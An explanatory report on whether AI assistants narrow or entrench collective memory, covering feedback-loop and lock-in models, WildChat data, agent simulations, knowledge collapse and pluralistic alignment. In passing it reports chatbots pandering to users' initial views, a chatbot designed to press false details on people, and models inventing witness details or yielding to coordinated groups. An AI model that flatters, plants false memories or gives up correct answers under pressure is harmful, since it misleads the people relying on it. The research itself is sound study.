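| Training weight on the north bank | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 7.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 6.14 | 0.53 |
| 0.67 (its share of the population) | 7.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 7.77 | 1.11 |

The assistant helps if its training data represent the two groups fairly or somewhat favour the smaller one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when both groups rely on the assistant equally and one is twice as large, giving the larger group a weight above 0.8 in the training data always widens the gap. But favouring the smaller group overcorrects if the groups mix freely, and it can amplify that group's views too much if they hardly mix at all.

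### How fast the assistant updates

A developer doesn't know exactly how divided a population is or how much each group relies on the assistant, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any training weights would narrow the learning gap in every situation within a wide range. Their main result is a proof that this depends on how quickly the assistant updates. Essentially no weights work if it updates faster than a certain threshold, but a range of weights works if it updates more slowly.

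| Persistence | A and B (best estimate 5) | The town, with a weight of 0.67 on the north bank (best estimate 6.67) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (fast updating) | 5.75 | 7.12 |
| 0.5 | 6.125 | 7.05 |
| 0.9 (slow updating) | 7.25 | 6.82 |

Slow updating brings the town closer to its best estimate but takes A and B further from theirs, because a slow assistant stays close to its first answer, which it computes from people's original estimates. That answer was exactly right for the town (6.67) but badly skewed for A and B (8). A fast assistant soon replaces its first answer with one based on beliefs that the northerners already dominate.

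Training weights fail the theorem's strict test if they widen the gap in even one possible situation. An assistant that updates quickly can still help a particular town, as this one does by moving the consensus from 7.5 to 7.12. Slow updating has no downside in the model because no news ever arrives, but a real assistant that updated slowly would have kept naming Francis as pope for longer.

### One assistant or several

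Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global assistant with local ones that each specialise in a topic. Suppose each bank has had a fire that killed 10 people, and only people on that bank know about it. People on the other bank start with an estimate of 0 deaths. The table keeps reliance at 0.3 and persistence at 0.5.

| | Final estimate for the northern fire | Final estimate for the southern fire |
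|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| One assistant that weights both banks equally | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| A separate assistant for each fire, trained on the bank that saw it | 8.9 | 6.6 |

A single assistant has to use the same training weights for both fires. Giving the north bank more weight improves its answer about the northern fire but worsens the one about the southern fire. Replacing local assistants with a global one always makes learning worse on at least one topic, according to the theorem.

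The comparison favours local assistants because it treats people who have never heard of a fire as believing that nobody died in it. In practice, such people tend not to write about the fire, so even a global assistant would learn about it mostly from people who know something. The result also requires someone to know in advance which group is well informed.

### How a loop can entrench a false belief

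In that model, the loop changes whose evidence counts. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a different danger, that a group counts the same evidence many times and becomes too confident to change its mind. They call this lasting entrenchment of a belief "lock-in".

Suppose 100 people are trying to work out how many died in the siege. Each finds a new document every month, and the documents are imprecise but right on average. Each person tells the assistant their estimate and how strong their evidence is. The assistant combines these reports and sends back its own estimate, which each person combines with what they have found.

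Trust is the factor by which a listener discounts the strength of someone else's evidence. At a trust level of 0.2, the listener treats it as one-fifth as strong as the other party claims. If $\lambda_1$ is the assistant's trust in each person, $\lambda_2$ is each person's trust in the assistant, and $N$ counts the people plus the assistant, the group settles on a false value when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

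With 100 people and one assistant, $N$ is 101.

| Both trust levels | $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | Estimates approach the truth |
| 0.2 | 4 | Estimates settle on a false value |

To see why, suppose each person starts with one unit of evidence, and ignore any new documents. At a trust level of 0.2, the assistant adds up a fifth of a unit from each of 100 people, which makes 20 units. Each person then adds a fifth of that, or 4 units. This is reasonable so far, because nearly all of it came from other people's documents. But people then report the 4 units to the assistant as if they were new evidence, and the next round trip turns them into 16, then 64. The group's confidence grows exponentially although nobody has found new evidence. New documents arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no effect on the estimate, which stays close to the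 one based on the earliest documents.

At a trust level of 0.05, one unit comes back as 0.25, then 0.0625. The amount that comes back keeps shrinking toward zero, and new documents eventually correct any early mistake.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In this theorem, "false" means only that the final estimate will not be exactly right, however small the error. In the example with trust levels of 0.2, the equations imply that the typical final error is less than a tenth as large as the error in a single document, because the early evidence came from 100 people. The group would be far too confident in a fairly good estimate. The outcome would be much worse if the early documents shared a bias, but the model assumes they don't.

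The model also assumes that people never take the feedback loop into account. Qiu and colleagues justify this by noting that users tend to see assistants as objective third parties. Even a user who knew about the loop would find it hard to correct for, because subtracting their own contribution would remove only a hundredth of the feedback. The assistant's earlier answers also come back through the other 99 people.

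Still, partial discounting would help. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), researchers trained language models to consider where reports came from, then put them in a simulated loop. In each round, the models received an AI-derived report and up to three human repetitions of it, none containing new evidence. The training reduced average drift and error by 65% to 77% in one family of models and by 79% to 91% in another. These results don't show whether people could learn to do the same.

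The assumption about group size matters most. If both trust levels stayed at 0.2 while the number of users rose to a million, the product would be 40,000, and every popular assistant would be far beyond the threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

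If the assistant averages its users' evidence instead of adding it up, its trust in each of 100 people is 1/100, and the product is $\lambda_2$ regardless of the number of users. Lock-in would then occur only if people trusted the assistant more than themselves. That could happen on subjects they know nothing about, but probably not on events they experienced themselves, such as their own wedding.

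Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in can also occur when trust changes slowly, as long as the product stays above 1. They list fact-checking and abilities that assistants acquire independently of people as forces that could prevent lock-in, but they don't model either. The model also can't represent a decisive event, such as the announcement of a new pope, because every document in it is equally imprecise.

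### Evidence from ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that seemed automated. They then used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", and arranged these in a tree with related concepts on the same branch.

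The main measure takes two concepts at random from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If these branches are usually large, users are discussing very different things. The score runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

| Test | Result on the main measure |
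|---|---|
| Trend in GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell (p < 0.05) |
| Trend in GPT-3.5 conversations | Diversity rose (p < 0.05) |
| Change in trend when the site switched to a new version | Turned downwards at all three switches (p < 0.05) |
| Effect of version updates on the most active 1% of users | Diversity fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

Results on the other measures are also mixed. In GPT-3.5 conversations, diversity rose significantly on three of the six measures and fell significantly on two. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, four of the six showed no significant change in trend. Among the most active users, all six showed a fall after updates, but only two of the falls were significant. On one of those two measures, each update was associated with a drop equivalent to losing 7% to 10% of the topics a user discussed.

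The downward turns at version switches are the most interesting result, because most other influences on conversations change gradually. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data. It may be better at some tasks, so that people ask it different questions, or it may refuse political questions more often. Either could reduce diversity without any feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues add that specialised work may have moved between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and that they do not know why the downward turns occurred.

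The analysis also measures what people asked about, not what they believed. Two users who both ask about abortion could hold opposite views, and a thousand people who ask about different battles could all form the same misconception about medieval warfare. WildChat therefore provides tentative evidence that users' topics narrowed after some updates, but almost no evidence on whether false beliefs became entrenched.

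### Simulations in which models play the people

Observing this feedback loop in a real population would take years, so researchers have simulated it using language models as agents in place of people. Qiu and colleagues gave 100 agents opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The agents repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised all their current opinions. The agents and the authority used the same model, GPT-4.1 nano. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme or the other.

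In the simulation about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions began evenly balanced at about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at around 0.9. Averaging alone can't explain that shift, and the model's own leanings may have contributed to it. The researchers also told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, which made convergence more likely.

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured how readily agents accept a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston when some of their ten peers accept it. They then linked 30 agents in a network and gradually added "zealots", agents that never give up the belief. Once everyone believed the claim, the belief persisted even after the zealots were removed. Creating a consensus took more pressure than keeping one, and this gap was widest for the least plausible claims. But the agents never learned what the temperature turned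 out to be. They also ran on small models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and some never accepted the claim when the researchers described them as highly sceptical.

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a group can talk an agent out of a correct answer, which it compares to the Mandela effect. Thirteen models answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after other agents had argued for a particular wrong answer. The other agents had no assigned roles in one version of the test, while in another they played roles such as an expert, a supplier of invented details and a doubter who comes to agree.

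| Model | Errors alone | Errors after an ordinary group | Errors after a group with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 74.8% |

To imitate long-term memory, the researchers also gave the agents a summary of the discussion and asked the questions again. After an ordinary group discussion, GPT-5 got 13.6% of questions wrong, fewer than it had alone. The figures for groups with roles are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 got 39.3% of questions wrong in this test but changed only 1.7% of its correct answers. Even if it had also repeated every earlier mistake, its error rate would have been only about 19%.

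These results show that agents can give in to a coordinated group. The visual Mandela effect in people is different, because they can falsely remember the Monopoly mascot wearing a monocle without anyone arguing that he does.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) reports 50,000 simulated group discussions in which some agents also consulted an assistant. Neutral assistants had more influence in groups whose members resembled one another than in mixed groups. The simulation covers the assistant's influence on the group, but the assistant did not learn from the discussions over time. Grisold and Schneider treat the results as hypotheses to test on people.

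### Do the agents behave like people?

Two 2026 studies compared agents directly with people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which 341 people rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could then change their own. The researchers gave 12 models each person's demographic details and personality scores and put the models through the same steps.

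Conformity here is the correlation between how far a rating was from the others' and how far it then moved. It was about 0.32 for people, and averaged 0.47 for models without built-in reasoning and 0.37 for reasoning models. Eleven of the 12 models conformed more than people did, and eight of these differences were significant. The twelfth model hardly responded to others.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the United Kingdom gave their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to predict each person's final view. When they were given the person's initial view, five of the six were not significantly biased in either direction. But all six predicted more frequent and smaller changes than people actually made, and most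 predicted too many neutral answers. When the models also had to guess people's initial views, all six failed.

Small differences like these matter more in a long simulation, and the lock-in simulation ran for 200 rounds. If people move 5% of the way towards the group in each round, 36% of their original distance from it remains after 20 rounds, compared with 12% for agents that move 10%. People who refuse to move at all matter even more, since a few of them can prevent a consensus that agents would reach. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift", in which agents respond after the first round to other agents' views, which may no longer resemble human ones.

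Neither study tested the models that Qiu and colleagues or Banerjee and Moghaddas used as agents, so the size of the bias in those simulations is unknown. The bias is probably towards too much agreement. Simulations can suggest how lock-in might happen, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is among people or how fast it would happen.

### Knowledge collapse

A loop can also reduce what a society knows without making anyone believe something false. Peterson called this knowledge collapse in a 2024 paper. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), that paper argued that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) defines knowledge collapse as a continuous narrowing of ideas. Model collapse, in which models get worse because they learn from other models' output, is a different problem but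 could contribute to knowledge collapse.

To see how narrowing could happen, suppose 60% of texts about a siege blame the town's fall on famine, 30% on treachery and 10% on disease. An assistant favours common answers, giving each explanation in proportion to the square of its share. People then write new texts based on those answers, and the next model learns only from the new texts.

| | Famine | Treachery | Disease |
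|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After one cycle | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| After two cycles | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |

Disease almost disappears as an explanation, although no text ever denied that it played a part. If disease was the true cause, the public would be further from the truth than before.

The result depends on discarding the original texts. If the next model learned from equal amounts of old and new text, disease would still have a 6% share after one cycle. This is one reason to doubt the most alarming predictions about model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in the literature and concluded that developers could readily avoid several of the best-known scenarios. But keeping the old texts would not help with new subjects, which would have no earlier human writing to preserve.

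Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar reach a similar conclusion in another 2026 model, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) reviews. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, and that contribution disappears if an assistant saves them the effort. A more accurate assistant can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, if they cut back on their own efforts enough. The review objects that nobody has measured how much people cut back, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself.

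### Fewer questions in public

*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a finding that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, with the largest drop for the most widely used programming languages. Reddit, which people use more for company than for answers, saw no comparable decline.

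In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined more than two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to rate the difficulty of a sample of questions about the programming language Python.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years after its release |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% |
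| Advanced | 15% | 54% |

Questions also shifted from common topics toward rare ones, which did not happen in a comparison period before ChatGPT. People seem to have stopped asking in public what an assistant can easily answer. Much of this decline may be harmless, since a website gains little from another copy of a basic question.

These figures are shares, so the number of advanced questions could have fallen even as their share more than tripled. That would have happened if the total number of questions dropped by more than about 72%. The total fell by even more on a smaller site for developers who use Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. According to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), the site received 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025, a fall of 90%. The typical wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to thirteen.

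Assistants were probably not the only cause of the Ethereum site's decline. The share of accepted answers written by its most experienced members had already fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. Programmers also took up assistants unusually early, so people who write about medieval history, for example, may behave differently.

If people share corrections with assistants instead of posting them publicly, there would be less to stop errors from passing back and forth between assistants and their users. Someone who finds the right death toll in an archive and posts it on a forum corrects it for every later reader, and perhaps for the next model, but mentioning it only to an assistant may correct just that conversation.

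## How large is the effect beside that of textbooks, broadcasters, Wikipedia and search?

An assistant's effect on a population depends on how many people use it, what they ask about, and how much each answer changes their minds. For example, an assistant can pass on a wrong death toll for a medieval siege only to people who ask about the siege, and most people never will.

### How many people ask, and about what

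OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, or about one person in seven worldwide if each user is a different person. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app had 1 billion users a month later.

Companies count users in different ways, so estimates that use one method are easier to compare. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that in May 2026 ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini had 662 million and Claude had 245 million, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google's own figure for Gemini that month was 900 million.

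A few products account for most AI assistant use. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, recorded the browsing of 308 Americans in a study that began in May 2025. ChatGPT made up 60% of their assistant use and Gemini 20%. Given the study's shares, two random uses would involve the same product about 41% of the time. People can get the same error more often than that, because different companies' models often give the same wrong answer.

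Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day. The share of adults who use chatbots at all rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026).

Far fewer people use AI assistants to look up facts. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

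| In the past week | Share of people, mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Saw an AI-generated answer in search results | 54% |
| Used any generative AI system | 34% |
| Used one to get information | 24% |
| Used one to research a topic | 15% |
| Used one to answer a factual question | 11% |
| Used one to get the latest news | 6% |

These figures count people, and counting conversations gives a different picture. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist in which 21.3% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for information. Gholami and colleagues put two-thirds of conversations in that category, but only about 4.3% of those, or 3% of all conversations, were factual questions. Most others in that category were requests for explanations or summaries. People learn facts from those too, since an explanation of why a siege failed will usually include who was there and how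 many died.

News remains a minor use of AI chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people worldwide get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% call AI their main source. Press Gazette (2026) reported that use was not rising in the UK and US. In Pew Research Center's August 2025 survey of Americans, 75% said they never got news this way.

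None of these figures separates history from other subjects. The share of people who ask about any particular event is therefore a guess.

### The average effect of one topic

A rough estimate needs three numbers:

$$\text{average shift} = \text{share who use an assistant} \times \text{share of users who ask about the topic} \times \text{shift per reader}$$

Take the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Suppose 49% of adults use an assistant, as in the United States, and 1% of those users ask about the strike in a given year, which is probably generous. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, people who read GPT-4o's default summaries ended up 0.1 points more liberal, on a five-point scale, than people who read Wikipedia's. The average shift across all adults is then

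$$0.49 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0005 \text{ points}$$

That is about 0.0007 standard deviations. A survey comparing two otherwise identical populations, one with assistants and one without, would need more than 30 million people from each to have a good chance of detecting it.

The same arithmetic applies to a false memory. Chan and colleagues' chatbot raised the chance that a person accepted a given false detail a week later by about 16 percentage points. In a country of a million adults, 490,000 would use an assistant, 4,900 would ask about the event, and 784 would come to hold the false detail, assuming that the assistant gave it to everyone who asked. The chance that two random people both hold it for this reason is about one in 1.6 million, so the average overlap between people's memories would hardly change, although 784 people would share the same mistake from the same source.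 The figure of 784 may be too high, because the chatbot in the study was designed to press the false details on people.

The effect is larger when many people ask about the same subject at once. If 30% of users asked about an election, the average opinion would shift by about 0.015 points, thirty times as much as for the strike.

The formula also leaves out people who receive an AI-generated answer without consulting an assistant. More people in the six-country survey had seen one in search results than had used a generative AI system. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported that AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, had more than 1 billion monthly users. Some people will also hear the answer from a friend. But an average over the whole population doesn't show how unevenly people are exposed. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used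 generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over.

### Adding up topics and years

Someone who asks about the strike may also ask about other strikes, protests and wars, and small shifts in opinion could add up. Suppose the 15% of people who use AI to research topics each week regularly read answers that all lean the same way, and nobody else does.

| How much of the shift survives | Shift in a regular reader | Average shift in the population |
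|---|---|---|
| One answer only | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Half survives until the next answer | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 90% survives until the next answer | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| All of it survives, after 20 answers | 2.0 | 0.30 |

The last row is a good reason not to multiply the effect of one answer by the number of answers. If each summary added a shift of two points, 20 summaries would turn a moderate into an extreme liberal, which is hard to believe. The third row is less implausible, but nobody has shown that the shifts accumulate.

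False details about many topics can make a population less accurate without making it noticeably more alike. Suppose an assistant gives one false detail about each of 1,000 events, and the figures for each event are the same as in the country of a million adults. The average person ends up with 0.78 false details, but two people will rarely hold the same one because they will rarely have asked about the same event.

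By contrast, two heavy users who had each asked about all 1,000 events would each hold about 160 false details. They would share about 26 of these by chance alone, which gives a mnemonic similarity score of 0.09 for the false details.

### How earlier sources compare

People have shared sources of information about the past for a long time. The table compares a typical example of each with an assistant.

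| | School textbook | Television news | Wikipedia | Search engine | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Most pupils who take the subject | Everyone watching | People who look something up | People who look something up | People who ask |
| Same text for everyone? | Yes, within an edition | Yes, at the same time | Yes, within a language | Same pages, possibly in a different order | No |
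| Visible authorship | Named authors and publisher | Named broadcaster | Editors' usernames | The publisher of each page | A company, sometimes with links to sources |
| Speed of revision | Years | Next bulletin | Minutes | As pages change | Immediate if it searches the web, otherwise the next model |
| Scope | Usually national | Usually national | One language | Global | Global |
| Can others inspect an error? | Yes, in any copy | Yes, in a recording | Yes, with past versions | Yes, on the page | Only by asking again or seeing a user's copy |

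The first row explains most of the difference in scale. Suppose a textbook passage about the strike shifted each reader by the same 0.1 points as GPT-4o's summary, and 90% of a year group read it. The group's average shift would be 0.09 points, about 180 times the estimate for the assistant. The textbook would not have to be more persuasive, because the school would have chosen the topic for everyone. But a new textbook reaches only people still at school, so it takes decades to reach most of a population, whereas an assistant can reach adults of all ages within a year.

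There is good evidence that textbooks change what people think. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues compared students who had studied a new politics curriculum with those who had studied the old one, using the different years in which Chinese provinces introduced it. Students who had studied the new curriculum viewed China's system of government more favourably and free markets more sceptically. This shows an effect on opinions, which could occur without any change in what students remembered about the past.

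Television still has a far larger audience for news than chatbots do. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports figures across 48 markets of 52% for television news, 51% for news organisations' websites and apps, and 54% for social media and video networks. A broadcast also reaches its viewers all at once, so they can discuss it that evening. People who ask an assistant about the same event in different months have no particular reason to discuss it with each other.

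Wikipedia is the closest precedent, because people go to it with their own questions. It can still direct many readers to the same part of the past. Taha Yasseri's *The Memory Machine* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes research showing that when an airliner crashes, readers also look up similar earlier crashes, which together can get more attention than the new one. The research measured attention, so it does not show what readers remembered.

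Wikipedia and assistants differ most in how people find and correct errors. If a Wikipedia article gives the wrong year for a siege, every reader sees the mistake, and anyone who notices it can correct the page for everybody. An assistant would make the same mistake in a private conversation, and might give the next user the right year. A historian who wanted to know how common the mistake was would have to ask the question many times, in several languages and with different user histories.

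Textbooks and broadcasters tend to make people within a country more alike while keeping countries different. An assistant with users everywhere could reduce the differences between countries, but perhaps not fully if its answers differ by language. Over half of ChatGPT's users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

Assistants also draw on the older sources. When an assistant accurately repeats a Wikipedia article, a reader who would otherwise have opened the article learns much the same thing. The assistant's own effect is the difference between what people learn from it and what they would have learned without it, so it depends on whether they would have looked anything up.

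### Do assistants replace other reading?

If people read only an assistant's answer, they see no other source that might contradict its errors. Gholami and colleagues examined this with two sets of browsing data. The larger came from Comscore's panel of American internet users. The researchers identified 4,394 people who started using assistants regularly between August 2023 and January 2024, and followed their browsing for twelve weeks before and after they started. Each week, they compared these people with others who had not yet started.

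After people started using an AI assistant, they visited more different websites per week, not counting search engines and assistants. The increase shrank over time but lasted several weeks. Searches also rose at first and then declined, but the later estimates are too imprecise to show whether people ended up searching less than before.

The 308 people in the smaller dataset had installed software that recorded their browsing in more detail. Gholami and colleagues divided this browsing into sessions, each ending after 30 minutes without activity. Among people who used assistants, only about 8% of sessions included one.

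| Type of session, among assistant users | Average number of sites visited |
|---|---|
| Search engine and assistant | 20.8 |
| Search engine only | 17.1 |
| Assistant only | Just over 6 |

Part of this gap arises because sessions that combined an assistant with search were also longer. After adjusting for session length and differences between users, combined sessions included about two more sites than search-only sessions. Assistant-only sessions did not differ significantly from search-only sessions.

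These results are evidence against the idea that assistants had cut their users off from the rest of the web, but they do not show that assistants made people explore more. Someone planning a move abroad, for example, might start using ChatGPT and visit dozens of new sites because of the move. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this and call the results descriptive. They cite a 2025 study by Padilla and colleagues, also based on Comscore data, which found that searches and visits to some kinds of website fell after people adopted assistants.

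The number of sites people visit is also a poor measure of whether they check facts. A user who accepts the assistant's wrong death toll for a siege and then visits three online shops adds three sites to the count without reading a second account of the siege. In the smaller study, when people switched from one tool to the other and did not switch back, 60% of the switches were from search to the assistant. They may have looked around first and then relied on the assistant for the final answer, but they may also have turned to it for help with writing.

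Gholami and colleagues' Comscore data end in 2024, when assistants were worse and less widely used. More recent figures from Google are consistent with these data but harder to interpret. Xinhua reports that in late 2026 search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. In July, Google credited AI features with increasing searches and sending billions of clicks to websites every week. But a search that ends with an AI-generated answer still counts as a search, so people may be searching more without reading more sources.

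People's own reports suggest that many do look further. Across 27 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of people used chatbots for news, and a little under half of them (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked to verify something. However, people who use chatbots for news tend to be unusually interested in news, and people may overstate how often they check.

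### Shared knowledge or plural memory?

People disagree about whether it would be bad if assistants made memories more alike. One view is that a population gains when more of its members know the same true things. In a related argument, John Burn-Murdoch wrote in the *Financial Times* in 2026 that assistants draw people towards expert consensus.

Some of the experiments support this. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot reduced people's errors on problems with a correct answer. The models Hewitt and colleagues tested tended to move average opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls, where citizens can question experts. But the chatbots in *AI Pandering* usually moved towards the initial view of whoever was arguing with them, so someone who rejects the experts and keeps arguing may hear less of their consensus than someone who asks once. An assistant can also draw people towards expert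 consensus only where one exists. There is a consensus on who is pope, but Russians and Italians still credit different inventors with the radio.

Yasseri worries about what a population loses as its members come to know the same things. Language models favour common answers, so they can leave out accounts that few people have written down, even when each answer is accurate. For example, a country might have deported the people of several villages while fighting a war it won. If an assistant accurately gives the date of the victory and the terms of the peace but leaves out the deportations, its users may never learn about them.

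Suppose that 4,000 out of 10,000 people know the date of the victory and 500 know about the deportations. After a generation of consulting assistants, 8,000 know the date and 300 know about the deportations. The average number of these facts each person knows has risen from 0.45 to 0.83, and two people are much more likely to have a fact in common. Someone who values shared knowledge would see a large improvement, though a descendant of the villagers might see the memory of the deportations disappearing.

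Yasseri does not measure this loss in people. He cites research showing that models can imitate average human behaviour but not its full diversity. That research is about what models produce rather than what their users remember. The best evidence on how assistants treat competing accounts is mixed. The models in Guey and colleagues' study credited Popov with inventing the radio more often in Russian than in other languages, so a national memory can survive if it has its own language. But the villagers' descendants might speak the same language as everyone else, and then nothing in a question about the war would show the assistant that a different account mattered to them.

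The loss also depends on what assistants replace. Yasseri contrasts them with Wikipedia, which has separate articles on the September 11 attacks and the conspiracy theories about them, and lets anyone see how editors settled a dispute. An assistant could make memories more varied than a single national textbook does, because users can ask it about things the textbook omits. But a user must already have heard of the deportations to ask for the villagers' side.

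Yasseri also worries that people may mistake an assistant's answer for agreement among many independent sources. Those who remember events differently may then think they are alone and keep quiet, which would make their account even rarer. Each step is plausible, but he cites no test of the whole sequence with assistants. Encyclopaedias may cause the same initial mistake, since their articles also present many sources in a single voice.

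Omissions matter more for atrocities, because survivors' accounts may be the main record of what happened and some survivors never write theirs down. *Preserving Historical Truth* found such omissions in models' answers about contested events, but the effect on remembrance is still unclear, according to *High-Risk Memories*.

Some scholars of memory worry more about what assistants add, because a model can produce a detailed account of something that nobody experienced. GPT-4 did this on a small scale when it added plausible details to witness statements. Invented details about an atrocity could also give deniers a reason to dismiss the true ones.

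The two sides could agree about the year of a siege, where any disagreement between people means someone is wrong. They differ over true accounts that people have limited time to learn. A survey that tested only well-known facts would miss the 200 people who no longer know about the deportations, so it would need to ask about the less common accounts separately.

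## What could stop errors from spreading together?

To keep an assistant's errors from spreading together, companies can vary its answers, users can change how they ask, and either can correct the errors later. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and researchers have tested some only on software or in theory.

### Presenting more than one account

Pluralistic alignment means designing models to reflect the range of views people reasonably hold instead of a single one. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms of it. Suppose 60% of historians blame a town's fall on famine, 30% on treachery and 10% on disease.

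| Form of pluralism | What the assistant presents | Who reads about disease |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three explanations in every answer | Everyone |
| Distributional | One explanation per answer, as often as historians favour it | One user in ten |
| Steerable | The explanation that fits a perspective the user asks for | Users who ask for that perspective |

The first form is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society accepts. It would preserve the rare explanation best, but it wouldn't keep people's memories different. Everyone would read the same three explanations, and those who remembered them all would have more similar memories than before. Distributional pluralism would keep users more varied, but each would read only one explanation.

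Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured Overton pluralism with 1,208 Americans and 60 opinion questions, such as whether to tighten gun laws. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted an answer as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

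The average model covered 39% of the viewpoints, while all eight models' answers together covered 69%. These figures probably understate how many viewpoints the answers mentioned, because people can see their view in an answer and still feel it represents them poorly. Most of the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group.

A company that wants its assistant to seem neutral may make it less pluralistic. Among the seven models also rated for political slant, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41 between pluralism and neutrality). Seven models are too few to show a general pattern, but a bland answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

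Developers can train a model to present several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with one small model, whereas an earlier method combined a main model with several others that each represented a community.

Listing more views does not always make an answer better. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support. An assistant that listed twenty explanations of the siege could cover all three that people support, but the answer's validity would be only 15%.

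Varying an assistant's answers on settled facts only adds errors. If the records show that a railway opened in 1846, an assistant that sometimes says 1847 or 1848 will mislead people who would otherwise have learned the right year. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked facts with an AI system that was always right, and their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. If everyone was equally likely to be right on each true-or-false question, the chance that two people agreed rose from 54% to 68%. This added agreement is desirable because it comes from more people being right. However, a model can also present its own mistake as settled fact.

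### Asking more than one assistant

A second assistant can expose the first one's error only if it doesn't make the same error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes mathematically when models trained on the same data will all fail on the same case.

Some errors come from chance events during training, such as the model's random starting point, so training the model again can produce a different answer. If each training run independently has a 20% chance of producing a particular error, three runs will all produce it less than 1% of the time.

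Other errors come from the data. Suppose one document in 1,000 gives the siege's true death toll, and a company trains its models on 1,000 documents chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the figure, in which case every model the company trains on them will lack it, however many it trains. If two companies each choose their own 1,000 documents, the chance that both lack the figure falls to 14%. To get it down to 1%, they would need about 4,600 documents between them.

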